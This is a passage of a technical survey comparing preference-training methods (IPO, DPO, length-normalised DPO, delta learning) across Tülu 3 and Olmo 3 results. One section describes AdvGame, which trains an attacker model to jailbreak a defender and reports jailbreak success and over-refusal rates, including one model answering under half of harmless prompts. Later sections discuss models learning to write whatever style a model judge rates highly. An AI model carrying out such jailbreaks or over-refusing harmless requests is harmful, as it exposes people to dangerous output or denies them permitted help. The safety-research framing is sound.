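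Another test included an option, c, that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as the regularisation weakened. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be much more common in real data, because a dataset covers only a small fraction of the possible answers and many of them appear once. The dataset printed for this test is puzzling, though, because it consists of one win for a over b and one for b over a, and neither loss should change the probability of c on that data. The actual run presumably included a comparison that c lost.

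Another example, with four options, has a similar problem. The fourth option beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth option and DPO the first. They attribute the difference to the outsized weight of the 99% result. But if all pairs are equally common, the published win rates also give the fourth option higher total log-odds than the first, 3.3 to 2.4, so the example is weak evidence that the two methods choose different winners.

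The experiments do establish the narrower point that τ keeps its influence under IPO when labels are unanimous. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

### Long answers and shared probability

Likelihood displacement can also happen under IPO, because its loss doesn't fix the total probability of the two answers either. In an appendix example by Azar and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform over three options and the data compare only the first two. Infinitely many policies minimise the loss, including some that put nearly all the probability on the third option. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) credits IPO with addressing the neglected KL penalty but objects to its pairwise loss.

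The bound also limits which pairs IPO can reverse. DPO seldom reverses a pair when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, and IPO makes this limit explicit. In the earlier hundred-token example, where the rejected answer's log-probability starts 50 higher, a target of 5 leaves the pair in the wrong order even after perfect training. Reversing it would require a τ below 0.01.

Answer length also creates a practical difficulty, because h in the original formula sums changes over all the tokens of an answer. A target of 5 is a large change for a one-word reply, but over a hundred tokens it averages 0.05 per token.

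Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used training library TRL, ran into this when it compared DPO, IPO and KTO in early 2024. (KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, can learn from single answers marked good or bad.) *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the guide to its training scripts, describes a sweep over two models and ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9 for each method. Hugging Face later corrected its IPO code to average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* also warned, in a guide to IPO, that users had to install the development version of TRL because of a discrepancy in the library.

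With the correction, which averages over tokens, a τ of 0.1 sets a target of 5 per token, or 500 for a pair of hundred-token answers. The original formula would set that target of 500 at τ = 0.001. The probabilities in the table above no longer apply, and the target is so distant that the length of the training run probably limits the policy more than the bound does. Results for "IPO" at a given τ are comparable only if the code treats length in the same way.

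The issue also affects other direct alignment methods. Because answers differ in length, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, examine averaging for these methods in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024).

### IPO on the model's own answers

The first substantial language-model result for IPO came from an online version, which trains on newly written answers instead of a fixed set. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the policy write two new answers to each prompt during training. A separate preference model estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first to the second. They computed the IPO loss for both possible labels and weighted each loss by the estimated probability of its label. Like RLHF, online IPO needs a second model and fresh answers,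 but it learns from both answers in a pair at once.

The change also alters the objective. Ordinary IPO trains the policy to write answers that beat those in a fixed dataset, while online IPO trains it to beat answers from the current policy, which improves during training. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the stable point is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies, each subject to a KL penalty, compete to write the preferred answer. At that point, neither policy can do better by changing alone. Online DPO does not generally share this property, except in trivial cases.

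They also proposed IPO-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), in which a mixture of the current policy and the reference model generates the answers. This keeps the training data closer to what the reference model would produce. In the experiments, the reference model had a weight of 12.5% or 25% in the mixture.

The methods were tested on summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter policy that had already gone through SFT. The preference model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. For every method except the reinforcement learning baseline, τ was tuned over five values from 0.1 to 10. Each method had three training runs. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the summaries of news articles in batches of 2,000 prompts.

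| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Win rate against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Online SLiC | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 72.7% |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. Both beat online DPO by more than the variation between runs, which was about three to four percentage points.

The advantage may partly reflect how the judge was prompted. PaLM 2 was told only to choose the better summary, with no mention of conciseness. A similar prompt had skewed GPT-4's verdicts in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, so a win rate alone cannot show that IPO produced the better style.

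When the team varied τ, the two losses performed similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster than DPO's at large ones. This is roughly what we would expect from their difference in scale, since the same τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model under IPO. Comparing the two methods at the same τ would therefore mostly measure that difference in scale.

### IPO-MD in safety training

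*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses IPO-MD to train models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its method, AdvGame, trains an Attacker model that rewrites requests at the same time as a Defender model that answers them. The Attacker is trained to get the Defender to comply with harmful requests, and to make harmless requests look dangerous so that the Defender refuses them.

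For each rewritten request, the Defender writes two answers, and a judge model picks the more helpful one if the request is harmless or the better "deflection" (safe information on a related subject) if it is harmful. The pairs therefore reward calibrated caution, whereas a dataset of only refusals would reward caution on every request.

The team compared IPO-MD with DPO-MD, which uses the DPO loss but generates answers in the same way. In both, the answers come from a running average of the model's weights over recent training steps, a low-compute substitute for the mixture in the original IPO-MD. Training started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All figures are percentages. The first three rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

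| Measure | Qwen, before | DPO-MD | IPO-MD | Llama, before | DPO-MD | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 11.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks | 31.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 69.6 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 58.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 100.0 | 94.4 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
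| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

Both losses made the models much safer without a large drop in scores on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with a model judge. On Qwen, the two losses performed similarly. On Llama, the model trained with IPO-MD more often answered harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, but it also complied more often with plain harmful requests.

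It is doubtful that the Llama result comes from IPO keeping the model closer to the reference model than DPO does at the same setting (0.1 for both). The formula that Paulus and colleagues print for the Defender multiplies the gap by an extra factor of β, which would put the target at 50 instead of 5. They also report a single figure for each method, with no measure of variation between runs.

The source of the training answers made a clearer difference than the choice of loss. When the team trained Qwen with the DPO loss on answers from the current model instead of the running average, the success rate of HarmBench jailbreaks rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, and that of harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 8.5% to 49.5%. A third version of AdvGame used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored answers individually instead of comparing them. On Qwen it was less safe than either preference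 method. On Llama it cut the success rate of harmful WildJailbreak prompts to 1.5%, but the model answered only 45.6% of the harmless ones.

AdvGame starts from models that had already completed their developers' post-training, so it does not test IPO as a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The bandit problems and the 770-million-parameter summariser do not test this either. The case for using IPO at that point in a general-purpose model's training is still mainly theoretical.

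## Conciseness: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct

DPO can make a model's answers shorter or longer, depending on the preference pairs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published the data and intermediate checkpoints of two pipelines in which length became an issue: Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 Instruct (2025). In both, scores on a chat benchmark rose sharply at the DPO stage. Ordinary preference data also made the Olmo models wordier, so the team had to filter the pairs to get concise answers.

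*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts. The team also tested how the starting point affects RLVR by running it on grade-school mathematics from a DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint it was trained from. Both runs reached the same training reward, but the SFT run moved further from its starting point. Starting from a stronger model usually gave better test results.

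### Tülu 3's preference pairs

For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. No rating measured tone or length, so anything the model learned about style came from what GPT-4o rated as helpful.

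Most of these pairs are off-policy, meaning other models wrote both answers. In a smaller set of 19,444 pairs, Tülu's own SFT model wrote one of the two. Adding such on-policy answers raised the average benchmark score compared with using only off-policy data. One likely reason is that lowering the probability of an answer the model would never write does little to change its behaviour, whereas its own answers reflect its actual habits. These answers are fully on-policy only at the start, because they stay fixed while DPO changes the policy.

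The final datasets held about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B model. Variety in the prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. When Lambert and colleagues expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts, the average score barely changed and the AlpacaEval score fell slightly.

### Averaging over tokens

Tülu 3 uses length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens:

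L = − log σ( β( Δ(chosen)/|chosen| − Δ(rejected)/|rejected| ) )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the two answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Suppose also that training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01 and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.01. In plain DPO the gap is 6 + 1 = 7, and 6 of that comes from the longer answer. In the normalised version the gap is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the two answers contribute equally.

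The change also affects the scale of β. The final Tülu 3 runs used β = 5. If both answers have n tokens, the normalised loss with that value equals plain DPO with β = 5/n, which is 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens and 0.01 for answers of 500.

Lambert and colleagues expected normalisation to help against length bias, the tendency of chosen answers to be longer than rejected ones, but it can only partly help. Every answer ends with a special token that marks the stopping point. When the rejected answer is shorter, DPO lowers the probability of stopping there and raises the probability of the tokens that continue the longer answer. Averaging over tokens changes the size of these two effects but not their direction, so the model can still learn to write more if chosen answers are consistently longer.

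### The comparison of algorithms

The team chose this loss after comparing it with plain DPO, PPO and SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. They ran the comparison on an early SFT checkpoint with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They did not test IPO.

| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
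| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Plain DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint, but it was also tried in six runs. The best run made a single pass over the data. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, the same loss scored 53.4. Plain DPO was trained only with three passes. At the same learning rate, the best three-pass run of the normalised loss scored 55.7, half a point more than plain DPO. The 2.1-point lead in the table therefore comes at least as much from shorter training as from the formula. The scores also average many skills, so they show little about how either loss affects length.

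A later experiment compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model for PPO only once and did not tune it, so they chose DPO because it needed less compute and left open whether PPO could do better.

### Tülu 3's scores at each stage

The team released every checkpoint, so readers can see what each stage contributed. The safety score averages six tests, which mostly reward refusing harmful requests, though two also reward answering harmless ones.

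| Measure | Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety | 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Safety | 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| MATH | 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| MATH | 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

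At every model size, DPO produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement in chat after SFT. This fits the claim that the middle step is responsible for style, at least as scored by a model judge. DPO also raised the two smaller models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about ten points, and lowered the safety score at all three sizes.

RLVR barely affected the chat scores, probably in part because it changed the models so little. The team kept a KL penalty in this stage, and the 70B model's divergence from its DPO checkpoint stayed well below 1 throughout. A heavier reinforcement learning stage, such as Olmo 3's, could do more damage to what the model learned from DPO.

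### Two sources of pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3 has two main versions, each available with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and is meant for everyday questions, where users don't want to wait for or read a long reply. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built about 260,000 preference pairs for the 7B Instruct model.

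For each prompt in the first source, Qwen3 32B, a capable open model from Alibaba, writes the chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model from the same family, writes the rejected one, with no judge involved. This method, called delta learning, trains on the contrast between a strong and a weak model's answers.

The second source updates Tülu 3's method, with GPT-4.1 as judge and about twenty models in the pool. The first attempt did no better on average than the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the pool had become too good, so that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They then required two of the four answers to come from smaller or older models, and rejected the worst answer instead of a random lower-rated one. A development version of the 7B model gave these results:

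| Preference pairs | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 LC |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-judged, first attempt | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| GPT-judged, weaker models added | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-judged, weaker models added and worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B against 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both sources combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

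The first attempt beat the OLMo 2 data by 12 points on chat (last column) but only matched it on average, so it would have looked like a success on AlpacaEval alone. Answers from good models apparently differ enough in style to teach a model what the judge prefers in chat, even when they differ too little in correctness to teach much else. The advantage of combining the sources is also narrower than the average suggests, because about two-thirds of the gain over the Qwen pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

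Another 10,000 prompts are multi-turn conversations. For half of them, a model added follow-up requests to an existing prompt. For the other half, the team generated related questions or paraphrases of the prompt and placed them before it as earlier turns. The two answers in a pair differ only in the last turn, so the label cannot reflect a mix of better and worse replies. The final turns come from either Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B or GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

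Olmo 3 generated none of the answers in these sets. On-policy answers had helped Tülu 3, but these results show that a model can improve a great deal without them.

### The 100-token cap

Both main sources favour long answers, for different reasons. Model judges such as GPT-4.1 tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Large models tend to write more than small ones, which gives the Qwen pairs a length bias even though no judge compared the answers. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs.

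Ettinger and colleagues observed that models trained on such pairs often learn the bias along with the intended lesson and then give considerably longer answers. Olmo 3 uses the same length-normalised loss as Tülu 3, with the same β = 5, so dividing by the number of tokens was evidently not enough to prevent this.

To solve this, the team kept a chat or multi-turn pair only if its two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. They chose that limit after trying several. They did not apply it to pairs about mathematics, code and science, since extra length helps with reasoning.

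This cap is crude, because it still allows the chosen answer to be 80 tokens longer in every pair, and it discards pairs in which the longer answer was rightly preferred because it explained something the shorter one left out. But it needs no change to the loss and no new labels, and it substantially reduced the average length of the model's answers.

Other researchers had already looked for remedies in the loss itself. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) deals with length exploitation, in which a model satisfies the DPO loss by writing more. One possible correction follows directly from the DPO derivation. Suppose the labels reflect a reward r(x, y) that includes a liking for length, and the developer wants a policy that maximises r(x, y) − α · |y|, which charges α for each token. Solving for r as before and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry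 model gives

L = − log σ( β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)) + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) )

At the start of training, every Δ is zero, so with α = 0.01 a pair whose chosen answer is 500 tokens longer has a weight w of only 0.007, because the difference in length already accounts for the label. If the chosen answer is 500 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.993. A cap discards both pairs, while with this loss the model learns almost nothing from the first and a great deal from the second.

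*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its method, LD-DPO, changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood to separate a preference for verbosity from a preference for content. In its experiments, answers became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved, especially in reasoning. The paper concludes that earlier methods had overemphasised length at the expense of quality.

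### Choosing the amount of data and the checkpoint

The best amount of preference data depends on the task, and adding more can improve a model's mathematics while making its chat worse. With the Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising. The team tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

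The mix of prompts had less predictable effects. Removing the chat prompts from a dataset of 100,000 pairs lowered the AlpacaEval score from 45.4 to 39.3, but removing the instruction-following prompts lowered it further, to 34.8. Increasing chat prompts to half the dataset did not help either, and the score was 44.7. Chat style seems to depend on the whole range of pairs, not just the conversational ones.

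For each length cutoff, Ettinger and colleagues took the best-scoring checkpoint, then chose among these by comparing performance with answer length and running vibe tests. The length-controlled model scored lower on benchmarks that reward long answers, particularly AIME and MATH, but it was "almost uniformly preferred" in the vibe tests, and the team decided to prioritise usability.

This loss in mathematics is relative to DPO without length control. The released 7B DPO model still scored more than 14 points higher on MATH than its SFT checkpoint. The cap did not apply to mathematics pairs, so brevity learned from chat apparently carried over to mathematical solutions, where the extra steps had been useful. LD-DPO improved reasoning with shorter answers, but that result evidently does not hold for every model and method.

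The vibe tests are the only direct evidence that people found the shorter model better, and they are weak. The testers were the developers, who wanted a concise model, and they published no counts. AlpacaEval 2 LC could not have settled the question either, because its scores don't reward brevity.

### Olmo 3 Instruct's scores at each stage

IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. The released models scored as follows.

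| Measure | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

As with Tülu 3, the large improvement in chat came at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning then undid some of it. The 7B model lost 2.4 points, which is small given that AlpacaEval scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The 32B model lost 9.9 points, which is over a third of what DPO had added and much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

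This happened even though reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Instruct also rewards good chat. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in its dataset are general conversation or questions, and a Qwen3 32B judge scores the answers to these. Unlike Tülu 3, Olmo 3 has no KL penalty at this stage, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the policy near its DPO checkpoint. The 32B model also nearly doubled its score on the AIME mathematics benchmark, which suggests that its behaviour changed much more than Tülu 3's did during RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

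### Reinforcement learning from a concise start

The team ran reinforcement learning on two DPO checkpoints. One was trained without length control and had the best average score. The other was more concise and scored slightly lower, but did better in the vibe test. After reinforcement learning, the concise model performed better. It also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while runs from the other checkpoint tended to become unstable or get worse sooner.

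Ettinger and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the 7B model. Training cut off every answer at about 8,000 tokens, so a model that fits more into fewer tokens can make better use of the space. A solution cut off before its final answer would get no reward. If a model would solve a problem in six of eight attempts, but four of the six run past the limit, only two get a reward and training discourages four sound solutions. A concise model would lose fewer attempts this way and would have room to lengthen its reasoning as training went on.

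If this explanation is right, a larger limit should reduce the problem. The team tried limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on both model sizes. They chose 8,000 for the 7B model and 16,000 for the 32B model because the opposite choices led to undesirable behaviour in an internal demo, but scores hardly changed with the limit. The similar scores count somewhat against the explanation, but the team doesn't say which DPO checkpoint these runs started from. If they started from the concise one, the model would seldom reach 8,000 tokens and so would gain little from a higher limit, even if the limit had held back the wordier model. A proper test would train both checkpoints with a 16,000-token limit and see whether the concise model still scored higher.

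The length gap of 538 tokens is only about 7% of the limit, which also casts doubt on this explanation. Ordinary chat answers are far too short to be affected, so the limit could matter only for long solutions in mathematics or code. It also explains a lower final score better than it explains instability. The wordier checkpoint may instead have had too much preference training, as several runs did in Leng and colleagues' experiments. The search that produced the checkpoints varied learning rate and dataset size, so length control may not have been the only difference between the two.

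The comparison is useful to developers even though it does not establish the mechanism. A lower mathematics score after DPO did not carry through to the final model, so choosing a DPO checkpoint by its benchmark average would have been a mistake here. Shortening answers during reinforcement learning instead looked less promising. Ettinger and colleagues tried rewards for keeping to a set length at that stage and found no benefit for later performance.

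### When models label the pairs and mark the test

GPT-4.1 chose the winners in Olmo 3's judged pairs and was also the judge for AlpacaEval, so the 7B model's chat score may have doubled only because the model learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval to make the test more reliable and cheaper, which means Olmo 3's scores are not comparable with Tülu 3's.

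Two results suggest that this is not the main explanation. The Qwen pairs, which GPT-4.1 did not label, raised the development model's AlpacaEval score from 23.8 to 46.1, while the best set of GPT-judged pairs raised it to 47.0. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, but the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels had no visible advantage. It scored 20.6, the same as with GPT-4o's labels and slightly less than the 21.5 with Llama 3.1 405B's.

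A broader objection remains, which is that these language models may share preferences that people do not, so replacing one with another would change little. The Qwen pairs also have this problem. Qwen3 32B, which wrote their chosen answers, scores 67.9 on the same benchmark with its thinking mode off, so Olmo was learning to write like a model that GPT-4.1 already rated highly. The gains in mathematics do not depend on a judge, but they are not gains in style. On IFEval, which is scored by a program and covers some aspects of form, DPO added 8.3 points for the 8B Tülu model and almost nothing for either Olmo model.

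The developers share some of these doubts. An appendix to *Olmo 3* defends AlpacaEval in a parody of the style that scores well on it, with exclamation marks, bold lists of pros and cons and an invitation to "delve". Despite the joking tone, they admit that they don't much like how high-scoring models write, but say that a small laboratory needs the attention a good score brings.

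## Leaving the stage out: the Olmo 3 Think ablation

To find out how a model would turn out if reinforcement learning followed SFT directly, researchers need an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Comparing the model before and after DPO isn't enough. The Allen Institute for AI ran an ablation on the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, its reasoning model, in what appears to be the most direct published test of skipping DPO in a general-purpose model. The version without DPO was somewhat weaker in both reasoning and chat.

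For SFT, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning written by QwQ-32B, an earlier open model. The DPO pairs came from a pool of 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B again wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, this time in thinking mode. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following, while a Qwen3 32B judge scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 1. One branch went straight from SFT to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other had DPO in between.

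| Measure | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

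Skipping DPO lowered the average score by 2.2 points. Even before reinforcement learning, the DPO model scored slightly higher than the SFT model did after it. Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.4 points to the DPO model and 1.8 to the SFT model, although Ettinger and colleagues write at one point that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The DPO model still finished ahead because its score was already higher before reinforcement learning.

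The gap is also less certain than it looks. A third of it comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the set, and without GPQA it shrinks to 1.6 points. The DPO branch finished ahead on eight of the ten benchmarks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the team ran each branch only once, and its noise estimates come from testing the same models repeatedly, so they don't include the variation that retraining from the same starting point would add.

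The two branches trained on different problems, which could confound the comparison. Before reinforcement learning, each starting model attempted every problem eight times, and the team dropped those it solved more than five times. However, the SFT model performed about the same when trained on the problems selected for the DPO model as when trained on its own, so the selection doesn't explain the gap.

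The choice of SFT checkpoint may matter more. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about the making of Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe an SFT model that scored lower than another but was far better after both had gone through DPO. The checkpoint that suits a three-stage pipeline may therefore not suit a two-stage one. A team that planned from the beginning to skip DPO might have chosen different SFT data and lost less performance.

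### The chat scores

None of the ten benchmarks measures chat. The only evidence on style is one set of curves tracking AlpacaEval scores during reinforcement learning. The SFT branch started at about 44 and the DPO branch at about 51, and the DPO branch kept its lead throughout. By contrast, the two branches ended at about the same level on Omega, a mathematics benchmark whose problem types also appear in the training prompts, and the SFT branch nearly caught up on AIME 2025.

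Ettinger and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning makes up for a weaker start when it improves a skill a great deal, but that the DPO branch keeps its head start when reinforcement learning brings no improvement. Chat is an odd case because reinforcement learning targeted it too. About a fifth of the training prompts were general chat scored by a judge, so the SFT branch got feedback on its conversational answers and still didn't catch up. This is the best support so far for the claim that preference pairs teach something about style that later reinforcement learning does not replace.

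The result is still limited. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scores 75.6 on AlpacaEval, far above either branch. The DPO branch was therefore trained on a better chat model's writing as well as given an extra stage of training. A fairer control would give the other branch the same answers through SFT before reinforcement learning. The judge also saw only the final answers, without the reasoning, and its verdicts don't show which qualities it favoured.

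SFT can supply much of the same polish. While choosing the SFT data, the team started with a mix of 100,000 reasoning examples and added other sources one at a time. Adding conversations from two public collections, with new answers written by DeepSeek R1, raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5. That increase is nearly three times what DPO later added to the 7B model, although the figures come from different base models. How polished a thinking model is without DPO therefore depends on its SFT data.

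### Learning from a contrast

The team also tested whether SFT on the DPO data could give the same benefit. They further trained a development version of the 7B model on the chosen answers alone.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| After more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
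| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, even though Olmo was imitating a much stronger model. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were worse than the examples Olmo had already learned from. A second round of SFT on a different mix of prompts can also make a model lose some of what it learned in the first, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The same answers helped when each was paired with a much worse one.

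This is delta learning, which Olmo 3 took from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They hypothesise that a pair of answers can improve a model even if both are worse than the model's own, as long as the difference between them points in a useful direction. In an early test, they took a public preference dataset and removed every answer from models at least as good as Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen answers cut Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 24.9 to 26.3.

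Their cleanest experiment is about style. Llama 3.2 3B put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues wrote answers with set numbers of headings and trained the model on them in different ways:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
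| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings. DPO taught it to turn nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the DPO data had more than three, because nothing in the DPO loss limits the model to that number. A small, consistent difference in style can have a very large effect, which helps to explain how length bias got into Olmo 3 Instruct.

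The same extrapolation can be useful. Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs in which the preferred answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. No judge labelled the pairs, and neither model was clearly better than the Tülu SFT checkpoint. Training on them raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, for which GPT-4o's ratings had cost about $10,000, gave 63.0. On AlpacaEval the trained model scored 36.1, twice the score of the 3B model that wrote the preferred answers.

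Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Think of the perfect classifier as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and rate every other classifier by its cosine with that direction. A student with a cosine of 0.7 gets about 75% of cases right. A teacher with a cosine of 0.5 gets 67% right, and a weaker teacher with 0.3 gets 60%. Imitating either teacher can make the student worse. But the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the right direction, and the student can improve by moving along it. The condition is

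(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers also points along the student's existing errors. In this example it must stay below about 0.15. With many dimensions, most pairs of teachers meet the condition, because unrelated errors rarely line up.

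In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, widening the quality gap within a pair helped up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and had little effect beyond that. Training on two of the pairs did harm. Both matched the 72B model with another model much stronger than Tülu (14B or 32B), and the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour, which resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described.

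### A stage for capability or for taste

Ettinger and colleagues use these results to argue for treating the middle stage, preference training, as contrastive training that improves capability after imitation has stopped helping. Earlier work treated it mainly as a way to match human values and tastes, so most developers of open reasoning models left it out.

Their results support this. DPO raised the 7B model's score by five points on AIME 2025 and seven on LiveCodeBench. It also raised pass@K on AIME, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, for every K up to 32. This matters because reinforcement learning, the next stage, can only make a correct solution more common if the model sometimes produces one. A method that only made the model repeat its most likely solution might improve the first attempt, but further attempts would be less likely to find a correct solution that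 the first had missed.

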